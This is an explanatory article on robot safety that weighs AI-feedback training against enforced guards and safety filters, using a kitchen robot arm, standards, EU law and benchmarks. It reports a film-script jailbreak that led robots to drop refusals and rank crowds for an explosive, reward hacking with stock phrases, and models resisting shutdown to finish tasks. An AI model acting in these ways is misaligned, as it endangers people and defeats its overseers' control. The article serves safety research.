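# Combining AI-feedback training with enforced rules to keep robots safe

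## Robots run by AI models, and two ways to keep them safe

Large AI models now run robots. A person gives an instruction in ordinary language, the model works from camera images, and the robot carries out movements that nobody programmed for that room or object. Researchers call such a system an embodied agent, meaning an AI system that perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot. Humanoid robots are leaving the laboratory. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 shipped in the first half of 2026, 272% more than a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid Robots, a new Gemini and OpenAI's house of disorder*.

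Safety engineering for robots is older than these models and was developed for a different kind of machine. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, trace it from standards against hardware failures and software faults to a later standard for robots that work beside people, which lists how much force, pressure and energy a human body can take. Those limits still matter, but they cover little of what can go wrong when a robot chooses its own actions after a spoken request. The filters that keep chatbots from writing harmful text are not enough either, because a harmless sentence can lead to a dangerous movement. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, use the term semantic safety for the common-sense limits that depend on what things are and mean. They give the examples of not putting a soft toy on a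 hot stove and not pointing a knife at a person.

Capable models do not reliably stay within such limits. *LEASH* (2026) put six models in charge of robots on a benchmark of risky situations and found harm rates between 9.06% and 76.92%. The two main remedies are to train safe behaviour into the model, often with another AI model as the judge, and to put explicit rules in separate software that blocks or changes the model's actions.

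One example is a robot arm fixed to a kitchen counter that helps someone cook. It carries a pan of hot oil from the hob to a trivet and hands over a knife when asked. The cook moves around and reaches across the counter without warning, and a child is sometimes in the room.

### From planner to motor

The software of such an arm usually has three parts that run at very different speeds. A planner, a large model trained on images and text, turns a request like "help me with dinner" into steps such as "move the pan to the trivet". A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and the current step into robot movements. A low-level controller turns those movements into motor commands and adjusts the commands when the motors and joints don't move as intended.

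In *Helix*, the humanoid robot maker Figure describes its own system, which runs at typical speeds. The slow model handles scenes and language at 7 to 9 Hz (times per second), and the fast one handles movement at 200 Hz. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* adds a third model beneath them, which handles balance and contact at 1,000 Hz. Other designs have a smaller gap between speeds. *NebulaVLA* (2026), for example, runs its planning part at about 10 Hz and its action part at about 20 Hz. The planner is slow because each run of a large model takes a lot of computation. One instruction therefore stays in force through many movements until some condition ends it, as *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) explains.

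Systems differ in how they divide these parts. Figure trained the two upper parts of the original Helix together and calls the pair a single VLA. Google DeepMind separates them. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes one model that plans, talks to people and tracks progress, and a separate VLA that moves the body. In *HEX* (2026), the VLA commands a humanoid's arms and hands directly, while a faster controller moves the legs and keeps the robot upright. The Chinese carmaker XPENG (2026) describes the same slow, fast and ultra-fast layers for its cars and its humanoid.

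Most VLAs learn by imitation. People steer a robot through a task, often by remote control, and training adjusts the model until it gives high probability to the movements they made. The result is a policy, a learned mapping from what the robot observes to what it does next. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in how many of these policies run. To save computing time, the VLA predicts a sequence of movements, called an action chunk, from one look at the scene, and the robot carries it out before looking again. An arm that takes 50 commands a second and executes 25 of them per look moves for half a second using an outdated view of the scene. Li and colleagues call this a "blind spot".

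Slow planning adds a second kind of staleness, because the fast part of the system always works from a somewhat outdated interpretation of the scene. *Leap-VLA* (2026) feeds the measured age of that interpretation into the part that produces movements, so that training can account for it. This matters for the kitchen arm whenever the cook steps up to the counter just after the planner's last update.

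### Training behaviour with AI feedback

Imitation teaches a policy what people did. It contains no measure of how bad a mistake is, and reinforcement learning supplies one. The policy tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Formally, the aim is to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An engineer might give the kitchen arm +1 for a pan on the trivet and −10 for touching the cook.

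That works where a formula can express what people want. Nobody has a formula for "harmless" or "considerate", so developers of chat models asked people to compare pairs of answers and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model, rather than people, compares the answers.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the original version in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wrote sixteen principles in ordinary language for each of the method's two stages and called such a list a constitution. They started with a chat model trained only to be helpful and collected 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. In one, a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app for it. The team then asked the same model to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen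 principle and rewrite it accordingly. In the rewritten answer, the model called the plan an invasion of privacy and advised against it. After four rounds of this per prompt, the team trained a model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

Next came the reward. The newly trained model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate feedback model chose between them in a multiple-choice question built around a principle. One principle asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Bai and colleagues kept the probability that the feedback model gave each option, not just its pick, and found that this worked much better. They trained a reward model on these comparisons. The usual way to do so is to give each answer a score s and treat

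P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

as the predicted chance that A wins, then adjust the scores until the predictions match the labels. Last, reinforcement learning pushed the chat model towards answers with high scores.

The AI supplied all the comparisons about harm, but humans still supplied 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness. In tests with paid raters, the resulting model was less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human feedback alone, and it explained its refusals, while earlier models had given evasive answers.

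It also had a fault that recurs wherever a policy is trained to maximise a score. With too much training, the model became harsh or ended its answers with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", which raised the score without helping anyone. A kitchen arm could fail in the same way by staying so far from the cook that it never delivers the knife.

The methods described so far were developed for chatbots. A robot's output is movement, which creates several problems for them. Critique and revision assume a draft that has had no effect yet, but a robot arm that spills oil cannot undo the spill. Trial and error is easy in text, whereas Li and colleagues note that rewards from physical trials are expensive to collect and that unsafe exploration by a robot can do real damage. Errors also compound. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds robot models, explains that a small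 slip puts the robot in a situation slightly unlike its training data, where a bigger slip becomes more likely. This is an example of distribution shift, in which a policy meets situations unlike those it was trained on. A judge for robots therefore has to assess whole movements and their consequences, and the policy needs somewhere safe to practise.

The constitution carries over more easily because a planner takes text as input. Sermanet and colleagues put written rules for robots in the prompt, without retraining the model.

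### The rule layer

A rule layer is software outside the trained policy that checks explicit rules and can block, change or stop an action. An intervention is any moment when it does so. Engineers can read the rules and change them without retraining the policy.

A safety check outside the policy can still use AI. Li and colleagues describe a system called RoboGuard in which a language model translates the sentence "Stay away from laptop" into a formula requiring the distance between the robot's hand and the laptop to exceed a set value at every moment. The model can get the translation wrong, but checking whether the robot satisfies the formula takes only arithmetic.

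A rule layer can act before the robot moves, as a guard, or during motion, as a safety filter. The guard checks the instruction or the plan and has time to use a large model. If the request is to give the knife to the child, the guard can stop the arm from ever picking it up. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) defines the safety filter as an operation that changes each movement command as little as possible to make it safe, just before the robot executes it. Many filters rely on a control barrier function (CBF), a function that is positive in safe states. For the hot pan, it could be the distance to the nearest person minus a safety margin.

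*VLPSA* (2026) shows how a filter can work with action chunks. The filter runs at a faster rate and follows the VLA's chunk as a desired path, departing from it where safety requires. This gives the arm a chance to react inside the blind spot if its information about obstacles is fresh.

A trained model can produce behaviour that looks like an enforced rule. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that Google DeepMind's planner halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes once the area is clear. This depends on the model detecting the person and calling the stop. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which covers the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, describes such stopping as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the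 others should cover.

### The knife and the pan

A robot arm can obey every limit on speed, force and distance and still do something dangerous. Suppose a cook asks it to pass a kitchen knife to Sam, who is four. The arm picks up the knife by the blade, moves slowly, stops well short of the child's body and offers the handle. Li and colleagues describe the fast loop that enforces such limits as "semantically blind" because it computes with positions and velocities, and represents a child only as a shape of a certain size.

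An engineer could add a rule about knives and children, and a guard could check it. Such rules are worth having, but someone or something must first recognise the knife and the child, and the list of hazards could go on indefinitely. It would also need to include a frayed oven glove and a stove that stays on after the cook has left. Sermanet and colleagues define semantic safety partly by the difficulty of writing out every case, and this difficulty is the main reason to train judgement into the model.

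The pan poses the opposite problem. Suppose the arm is carrying it at half a metre per second, following a sensible plan that any guard would approve, when the cook suddenly reaches across for the salt. Li and colleagues estimate that large models can monitor at about one check per second, so the pan would travel about 50 cm between checks. At 100 Hz, their figure for the fast loop, a filter can issue a new correction every 5 mm. Better models have not removed this difference. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 places events in a video with an average error of 0.96 seconds, and that figure does not include reaction time.

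A fast policy might avoid the hand without any filter. Figure's runs at 200 Hz and takes in new images as it moves. But whether it swerves depends on what its training contained, and demonstrations with a hand in front of hot oil are dangerous to record. With an explicit limit, an engineer can at least specify how far the arm must stay from a hand and test whether it does.

The protection is still partial. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) describes a filter that works without retraining the policy, so its results show the effect of enforced rules alone. On its moving-hazard benchmark, collisions fell from 65.62% to 27.27%, and safe success (tasks finished without a safety violation) rose from 29.35% to 50.43%. The filter also depends on a slower vision-language model to name the hazard at the start of each run. A detector then finds the hazard in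 the image, and the system uses depth measurements to represent it as an ellipsoid for the arm to avoid. If the model names the kettle but overlooks the cook's hand, the filter will keep the arm away from the kettle but won't protect the hand.

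## Deciding what to train and what to enforce

A designer who accepts that a robot needs both trained judgement and enforced limits still has to divide the work between them. Some researchers would leave nearly all of it to the model, while others would give nearly all of it to limits enforced outside the model.

### Leaving safety to the model

In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) reject the view that safe behaviour should come from the model itself, through training on human feedback, on a constitution, or on safety material included from the start.

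The best argument for this view is that training can cover more situations than enforced rules. *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety* points out that people rarely write down rules such as not passing a blade edge-first, and that the same act can be right or wrong for reasons no sensor measures. For example, chest compressions that break ribs are correct during resuscitation but criminal otherwise. Software that compares sensor readings with a list will miss many such cases. A model trained on a great deal of human writing has picked up some of these norms, although nobody knows how many.

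Most outside guards check a plan written in words, but some newer systems plan in an internal numerical representation of the scene and never produce a readable plan. This leaves a guard little to inspect, so safety depends more on what the model has learned.

Kim and colleagues reply that if the model is the only safeguard, nothing can stop its bad decisions from reaching the motors. Real-world datasets contain very few catastrophes, so models learn least about the most serious failures. Users can also persuade a model to do things it would otherwise refuse. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, reports tests in which AI-controlled robots refused direct orders, such as to hit someone. When he and his colleagues presented their requests as dialogue for a film script, the refusals stopped, and a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as the best places for an explosive device. Barez does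 not name the models, and newer ones may resist that trick. Even so, a safeguard that depends on how someone words a request is a poor last defence.

*Open Questions in Physical AI Safety* concedes that the case for outside enforcement would weaken if trained safety proved reliable in the field under distribution shift and deliberate attack. The harm rates in the LEASH benchmark, 9% to 77%, are far too high to meet that standard.

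### Moving control outside the model

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, go furthest in the other direction by proposing to move all control over execution into a separate layer. This layer determines which skills the agent may use, checks rules, monitors the robot at work, handles recovery from faults and lets a person take over. The agent still understands the task, plans it and chooses skills.

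Qin and colleagues argue from engineering practice that when safety logic is scattered through prompts, agent code and controllers, nobody can audit it or test it separately. Engineers can analyse a dedicated safety layer by itself and change its rules for each site without changing the agent. For example, an action that is fine in simulation may need a person's approval when the robot works beside people. The idea has a long history in control engineering. Qin and colleagues cite the Simplex architecture, in which a trusted controller can override one that performs better but has had less verification. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) also argues that stronger guarantees often require separating capability from safety.

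An enforcement layer applies only the rules it is given and reacts only to what its monitors detect. In Qin and colleagues' simulated trials, unsafe execution still continued in 22.2% of cases after conditions drifted. Purely physical rules can also be blunt. Barez proposes an emergency brake that works when the AI fails, and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. The brake is sensible, but a kitchen arm that can never enter the space around a person can't hand the cook a spoon. Barez also observes that pouring from a kettle is the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A rule about the movement alone can't allow the first and prevent the second.

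### Using several layers

*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2026) calls for layered safeguards that take context into account. Hamed Hassani, a co-author, explains that "safety can't rest on a single guardrail at the end". Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) summarises the paper's three lines of defence. Developers would put explicit rules in the model's prompt, add safety checks at several stages of the system, and include safety information in the training data.

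Layers help only if they fail at different times. The chance that a hazard gets past both the policy and the guard is

P(both miss) = P(policy misses) × P(guard misses, given that the policy missed).

If the policy and the guard each miss 5% of hazards and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 0.25%. That rises to 5% if the guard misses exactly the hazards the policy misses, in which case the guard adds no protection. Kim and colleagues therefore want a guard that shares no parameters or training objectives with the model it checks, and shares as little training data as possible. They admit that this is hard when the guard is itself a large model, because even models from different companies may share data and design choices. They ask for ways to measure the overlap.

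Extra layers also make a robot more cautious. Kim and colleagues warn that if every layer applies its strictest standard, the robot rejects workable plans and stops unnecessarily. They propose coordinating a "decision gate", which screens plans, with an "action gate", which corrects commands. These correspond to the guard and the safety filter, respectively. The guard may approve a somewhat risky plan if the filter can keep the necessary distance while the robot carries it out.

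None of these proposals includes a built robot that combines AI-feedback training, a guard and a safety filter. Kim and colleagues' design could use all three, but they present it as an architecture with worked examples and report no tests. A company may have built such a robot without publishing the details.

### Explained judgement and a few fixed limits

Anthropic's current constitution for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), addresses the related question of how far a trained model should follow rules and how far it should use judgement. The previous constitution was a list of separate principles. The current one mostly explains reasons instead, but includes a short list of "hard constraints" for things the model should never do.

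They argue that rules fail in situations their writers did not foresee, and that training on a narrow, unexplained rule can teach the wrong lesson. A model that must always recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the person, may learn to put protecting itself above helping. Similarly, if training rewards the kitchen arm for freezing whenever someone approaches, without regard to the reason for freezing, it may freeze while holding hot oil over the cook's forearm.

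It is uncertain how well values learned in conversation carry over to a robot. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* cites an experiment by Sharrock and colleagues in which Claude, steering a robot, photographed confidential material when a user asked. The institute, a non-profit that promotes research on the risks of physical AI, says the same model refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text, and concludes that the restriction was shallow. This is one early demonstration, and training on robot tasks might fix the problem. Anthropic also acknowledges limits in *Claude's new constitution*, which says that it is for general-access models, that some specialised models do not fully fit it, and that behaviour may depart from it.

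A hard constraint in a constitution exists only as trained behaviour, so it cannot replace a rule layer. Askell and colleagues' most useful point for robots is that fixed rules make sense when mistakes have severe consequences, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model.

### Five tests for a requirement

These arguments suggest five things to ask about any requirement: whether sensors can measure it, how fast the robot must act, whether the harm is reversible, how much depends on context, and whether someone must audit the rule or change it from site to site.

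Measurement comes first because a safety filter can't work without it. "Keep the hot pan at least 1 m from any child" becomes

h = d − 1 ≥ 0,

where d is the distance in metres from the pan to the nearest child. A requirement like this has two parts. A trained model has to recognise the child and know that the pan is hot, and after that the check is arithmetic.

Kim and colleagues apply this division to a kitchen example. A robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A guard with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would cancel the plan, leaving the robot stopped with the pan in its grip. They would instead set a keep-out region that moves with the child, with a clearance of 1.0 m for burns rather than the 0.3 m for ordinary collisions. The filter slows the robot and steers it to a more distant place to put the pan down. The guard intervenes only if the filter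 cannot maintain the clearance.

The time available decides whether a guard is fast enough. Suppose the arm moves the pan at 0.5 m/s straight towards a child who is running towards it at 1.5 m/s. The arm brakes at 1 m/s², gently enough to keep the oil in the pan, and so takes half a second to stop. While it brakes, the pan travels 0.125 m and the child 0.75 m. Before it starts to brake, the gap shrinks by 2 m every second. The distance needed, in metres, is therefore

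2 × reaction time + 0.875.

A filter that reacts in 0.01 seconds needs about 0.9 m, which fits inside the 1.0 m clearance. A guard that checks once a second may need 2.9 m, more than many kitchens have. The filter has only about 0.1 m to spare, and a 0.1-second delay in the camera and motors would add 0.2 m, so the arm would then have to carry the pan more slowly or keep farther away.

Irreversible harm is a reason to enforce a rule. A burn meets Askell and colleagues' condition that a mistake be severe. Occasionally putting a mug on the wrong shelf does not, and it does less harm than a rule that keeps interrupting the work. But interventions can also cause irreversible harm. *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety* describes a robot that freezes while holding something hot or sharp and a drone that halts and falls out of the sky. Anyone who enforces a rule has to work out what the robot will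 do when the rule takes effect.

Requirements that depend on context are usually better handled by training. Whether the arm should pass the cook a knife depends on what the cook is doing, who else is near and whether the cook has a free hand. But if someone might lie about the context, the requirement also needs a guard. For example, a user might get the arm to pass a knife to four-year-old Sam by claiming that he is an actor playing a chef. The guard should take Sam's age from a household profile or a camera and ignore what the user says about it.

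The last test is whether the people responsible for the robot need to see or change the rule. An inspector may need to see it and a record of when it took effect, and an owner may need to change it when a baby arrives or a guest has an allergy. The owner should be able to do that without retraining the model. Garikapti, in *AGI Robotics Safety and Alignment Framework*, proposes checking each command against the robot's current role, its hardware, its surroundings and the user's level of authorisation, all of which can change while the trained model stays the same.

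### What standards and law require

ISO 10218, the best-known robot safety standard, does not cover a home kitchen. ISO revised both parts of the standard in 2025. The first, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), applies to industrial robots and excludes service robots and household consumer products. The second covers complete robot installations and excludes places where the public has access (ISO, 2025). ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists changes to the first part, including clearer requirements for functional safety (the reliability of the safety controls), a way to test a robot's maximum force, and cybersecurity.

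The second part has also absorbed ISO/TS 15066, the specification for robots that work beside people, according to the machinery-safety company IBF Solutions. It covers three ways of working together: a person may guide the robot by hand, the robot may slow or stop as someone comes close, or the two may touch if the robot's power and force are limited. Contact limits suit a safety filter well because sensors can measure force, but a push that is tolerable from a rounded gripper can injure someone if the robot is holding a knife.

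ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, comes closer to covering the kitchen arm. In mid-2026 its second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval. Standards for humanoids are further behind. The engineering association IEEE (2025) reports that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable when they stand still. A humanoid has to balance continuously, so the simplest emergency stop, cutting its power, can make it fall and may be dangerous. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* addresses such machines, but it excludes household use and was still a committee draft in mid-2026.

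A trained policy is also hard to certify. Industrial safety standards are written for equipment whose behaviour engineers can predict, and *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety* reports that they contain no accepted way to certify a learned controller. Manufacturers therefore have a practical reason to put the most critical limits in a small, conventional program.

European law covers software in more detail. The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 will replace the existing Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The regulation excludes household appliances that fall under EU electrical-safety law, so the maker of a home arm would first have to establish which rules apply. The regulation applies more clearly to an arm in a restaurant kitchen.

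Several of the regulation's requirements favour enforcement. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. An arm that learns in a customer's kitchen therefore must not learn to treat 60 cm as a safe distance from a child. Machines whose behaviour evolves must stay within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. If software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data about its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

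The regulation also requires an emergency stop to end the danger as quickly as possible without creating new risks. The stop may trigger protective movements, and it counts only as a backup to other safeguards. The machine must not let anything it holds fall or fly out, so a stop that opened the gripper over the hob would break the requirement even if the arm stopped correctly.

Other duties require the trained part of the system. Where relevant, a machine with evolving behaviour should tell its operator in an understandable way what it is going to do and why. A planner can explain why the arm is reaching for the salt, but a safety filter can't because it has no information about the reason.

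The choice between training and enforcement also affects who must approve the machine. According to a European Parliament summary, an independent body must assess certain products, including safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The wording doesn't make clear whether this covers a model that stops learning before sale. A filter that computes distances with a fixed formula doesn't raise this question, but the learned detector that supplies its measurements might.

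*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, places machinery under a more limited part of the EU's AI Act. The Act had earlier seemed likely to add a second set of technical requirements for such machines. Instead, the European Commission must write the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028, but their exact wording is not yet known. The new law already defines a safety component to include anything meant to prevent or reduce risks to people, and anything whose failure endangers them. A detector that keeps hot pans away from children clearly qualifies. A VLA that carries the pan may qualify too, because its failure could burn someone, and this would be harder to dispute if the VLA were the only protection.

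### Sorting the kitchen arm's requirements

Eight requirements for the arm show how the tests work together. The second column gives the part of the system mainly responsible for each requirement.

| Requirement | Main responsibility | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed and contact force within set limits | Safety filter | Sensors can measure both, and contact happens too fast for a guard. |
| Keep a hot pan at least 1 m from a child | Safety filter, using trained recognition | A burn is irreversible, and the child may arrive in under a second. |
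| Stop on command without dropping anything | Rule layer, with a physical stop button | It must work when the model is wrong, and an inspector must be able to test it. |
| Never give a knife to a child | Guard, supported by training | The harm is severe, users may argue, and the arm can wait for the check. |
| Put no nuts in this household's food | Guard | The rule differs between homes, and the owner must be able to change it. |
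| Offer a knife handle first, when the cook is ready | Training | The right movement depends on the knife, the grip and the cook's attention. |
| Notice hazards that nobody listed, such as a frayed oven glove | Training | No list of such hazards is ever complete. |
| Keep out of the cook's way | Training | Mistakes are easy to correct, and cooks differ in what bothers them. |

The stop button should act on the arm without going through the model, because training may not be enough to make the planner obey "stop". *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety* reports that models from several developers have resisted shutdown so they could finish a task, and that the behaviour persisted on physical robots even when the instructions told them to allow shutdown. The button should also start a prepared movement that sets the pan down or holds it level, because if the arm simply stops while holding hot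 oil, the cook has to deal with the pan.

The knife rule depends on the guard recognising a child. If the guard mistakes a small adult for a child, the cook has to fetch the knife, but if it mistakes a child for an adult, someone may get cut. The second mistake is much worse, so the guard should refuse or ask whenever it is unsure. Training still matters because a planner that has learned why children should not have knives may also hesitate to hand them a skewer or a peeler, which the rule doesn't cover.

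The guard can reject a recipe that contains nuts, but it cannot detect from the plan that someone has refilled the flour jar with ground almonds. Requiring the arm to scan a label before it opens a container would help with packaged food, but if a jar has no label, the arm should ask the cook what is in it.

The robot learns to hand over the knife mostly through training, because a good handover takes timing and attention. The enforced limits still apply during the handover, and the filter can cap the blade's speed near any hand, whichever way the handle points.

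The division between training and enforcement can also change after the robot goes into use. If owners keep reporting damaged oven gloves near the hob, an engineer can add a check for them to the guard. The model should keep its training on the subject, because the next hazard may be something the check doesn't cover, such as a tea towel.

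## Writing the rules

Engineers can put a robot's constitution in the model's prompt, use it to judge behaviour during training (sometimes as a scoring rubric), or turn its sentences into checks for the rule layer. All three depend on the quality of the constitution's sentences.

### From hand-written rules to generated ones

Google DeepMind wrote an early robot constitution by hand for AutoRT (2024), a system in which large models proposed tasks for office robots that were collecting training data. The team adapted the most general rules from Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, starting with the ban on injuring a human being. More specific rules excluded tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances, and others described the limits of the robot's body, such as having only one arm. The team put these rules in the prompt and added other safeguards. The robots stopped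 when the force on their joints passed a threshold, and a supervisor with an off switch kept them in sight.

Broad bans suit a robot that is collecting data, because it can skip any doubtful task and pick another. They are less practical for a kitchen arm, which could do almost nothing if it had to avoid knives, kettles and people. A hand-written list of bans also covers only the hazards its writers thought of.

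A year later, Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, published a way to generate the rules from data. AI models alter pictures of real scenes to add a hazard. A model then writes a context for each altered scene and instructions that someone might give a robot there, and derives rules from these cases. For the kitchen arm, the original picture might show a pan on the hob, and the altered one might add a toddler reaching up to the counter. The instruction might be "move the pan to the front burner", and the rule "do not put hot cookware within a child's reach".

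Repeating this over many pictures gives a long list of overlapping rules, so the next step is to merge similar ones. Merging makes a constitution shorter and more general, but it can remove the detail that made a rule sensible. For example, merging the toddler rule with one about a kettle near someone's elbow might produce "keep hot things away from people", which would stop the arm from serving tea.

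The last step, automatic amendment, repairs rules of this kind. A language model looks for counterfactual cases (imagined situations in which following the rule would be wrong) and rewrites the rule to allow for them. The tea rule might gain the words "unless an adult has asked for them and is ready to take them". In a second round, the model might produce the case of an adult who has asked for tea but is holding a baby, and add another exception.

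Amending one constitution raised its agreement with human labels from 68.7% to 80.6%, removing about 38% of the disagreements. That is a large gain for a process that needs no new human-written rules. But the process can only fix failures in scenarios that a language model can generate, and each exception makes the rule longer and harder for an owner or an inspector to follow.

### What the ASIMOV benchmark measures

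The human labels belong to the ASIMOV benchmark, which the same team built to test whether models recognise unsafe situations and instructions. Its material comes from real scenes and hospital injury reports. Sermanet and colleagues report that the published version contains about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. This scale was possible because models generated the scenarios.

The team compared constitutions of different lengths with hand-written rules and with no constitution. A short, general constitution applies to more situations but leaves more to the model's interpretation. A long, specific one is clearer about the cases it lists but may not cover others. A generated constitution did best, at 84.3%.

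The 84.3% averages a normal test and one with good and bad swapped, so it is not the rate to expect in ordinary use. The generated rules also came from much the same process as the test scenarios, which may explain part of their lead over hand-written rules. A constitution for a particular kitchen should therefore be tested on cases that were not used to write it.

These percentages measure judgements about scenes and instructions, not a robot's actions. The team also showed a robot rejecting instructions that broke its constitution, but a rejection happens before any movement. A model that judges well can still act badly. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents controlling robots were told to avoid obstacles but still knocked them out of place in most runs. One agent discussed the obstacles in its written reasoning, then made plans that ignored them.

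### Later versions and newer models

The second version of the benchmark is much smaller, with 770 items, and more carefully labeled. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) divides it into written scenarios, videos and pictures.

The 319 written scenarios come from injury reports that US hospital emergency departments filed in 2023. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model must name the most likely injury and its severity, then judge how a proposed action, such as alerting the grandmother, would change the risk. Five people answered the same questions about each scenario, and the team dropped those on which the five disagreed too much.

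GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the type of injury correctly 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse at judging actions, with a top score of 74% for an action's effect on the risk and 66% for the severity of the injury that could follow. A robot most needs to be good at judging actions, because the actions in question are its own movements.

The models found video harder than text. On 287 short generated clips, the gap in recognising risks was 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. The models also had to name the last moment when a humanoid could have prevented the injury, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average.

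The 164 pictures test rules about the robot's own body. The model reads a limit, such as a maximum load of 20 kg, and points to the objects in the picture that it may handle. Models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases, most often when it concerned the shape or type of the gripper. Jindal and colleagues then trained a Gemini robotics model on 200 such examples. They taught it to list every object and mark whether each one satisfied the limit before answering, and used reinforcement learning to penalise any forbidden choice. The trained model broke fewer limits than all the other models, and its reasoning was half as long as before. A rule that a model applies badly may therefore need more training examples rather than better wording.

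All these scores date from September 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. In July 2026 Google DeepMind introduced a third version, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a planner while it directs other software. According to Parada, it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe calls involving the VLA, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. This is closer to what a robot does than answering questions about a picture, but it still tests the planner's decisions and not the robot's movements.

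The launch announcement had no scores for ASIMOV-Agentic, but it charted two separate safety tests. One measures how well a model follows safety instructions about physical limits, and the other how well it notices people nearby. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, lists the figures:

| Model | Follows safety instructions | Notices people (1 m test) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
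| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |

The older of the two Google DeepMind models in the table came out only in April 2026. Although it was built for robots, it did far worse on both tests than general-purpose models. Anyone who updates the model in a robot should therefore run the safety tests again, even if the constitution stays the same.

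The planner scores highly for following instructions, but at 93.0% accuracy in the 1 m test, it is too unreliable to enforce the kitchen arm's hot-pan rule by itself. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's official documentation, advises against relying on the robotics models for safety-critical work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

A general benchmark also cannot cover the rules of one household. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after their release, calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient because the benchmark tests a model and does not determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. A planner could get a perfect score and still put walnuts in the salad of a guest who is allergic to them, if nobody had written a rule against it.

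### Why people and models read the same rule differently

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift and gave it Asimov's laws. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, "through inaction", to let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey people unless this conflicts with the first. GPT-4 learned from earlier passengers that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown. A couple then got in and insisted on going to the lobby.

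GPT-4 shut the lift doors and locked the couple in to keep them safe. When told that time had passed, it let them out because confinement now seemed more harmful than release. Both decisions were defensible readings of "harm" under the same laws. Newer models may handle this scenario better, but they would still have to choose between those readings.

He and colleagues distinguish ambiguity in a rule's wording from ambiguity in its application. A principle such as "minimise harm" is vaguely worded, since harm may or may not include distress or damage to a reputation. Even a precise rule needs interpretation in a case that its writers did not expect. Such ambiguity affects training as well as prompting. If an AI judge interprets "harm" narrowly in one comparison and broadly in the next, the policy learns from inconsistent labels.

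One can measure the disagreement. Suppose a panel of models judges whether an action complies with a rule, and a share p of them answers yes. The entropy of their answers is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. If nine out of ten agree, it is about 0.47.

He and colleagues tried two ways to lower the entropy, both taken from legal practice. The first revises an ambiguous rule until the judges agree more, as a government agency turns a vague statute into detailed regulations. The second keeps the rule as written and tells the judges how to interpret it. Both made the judgements significantly more consistent, though the test involved no robots and used 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

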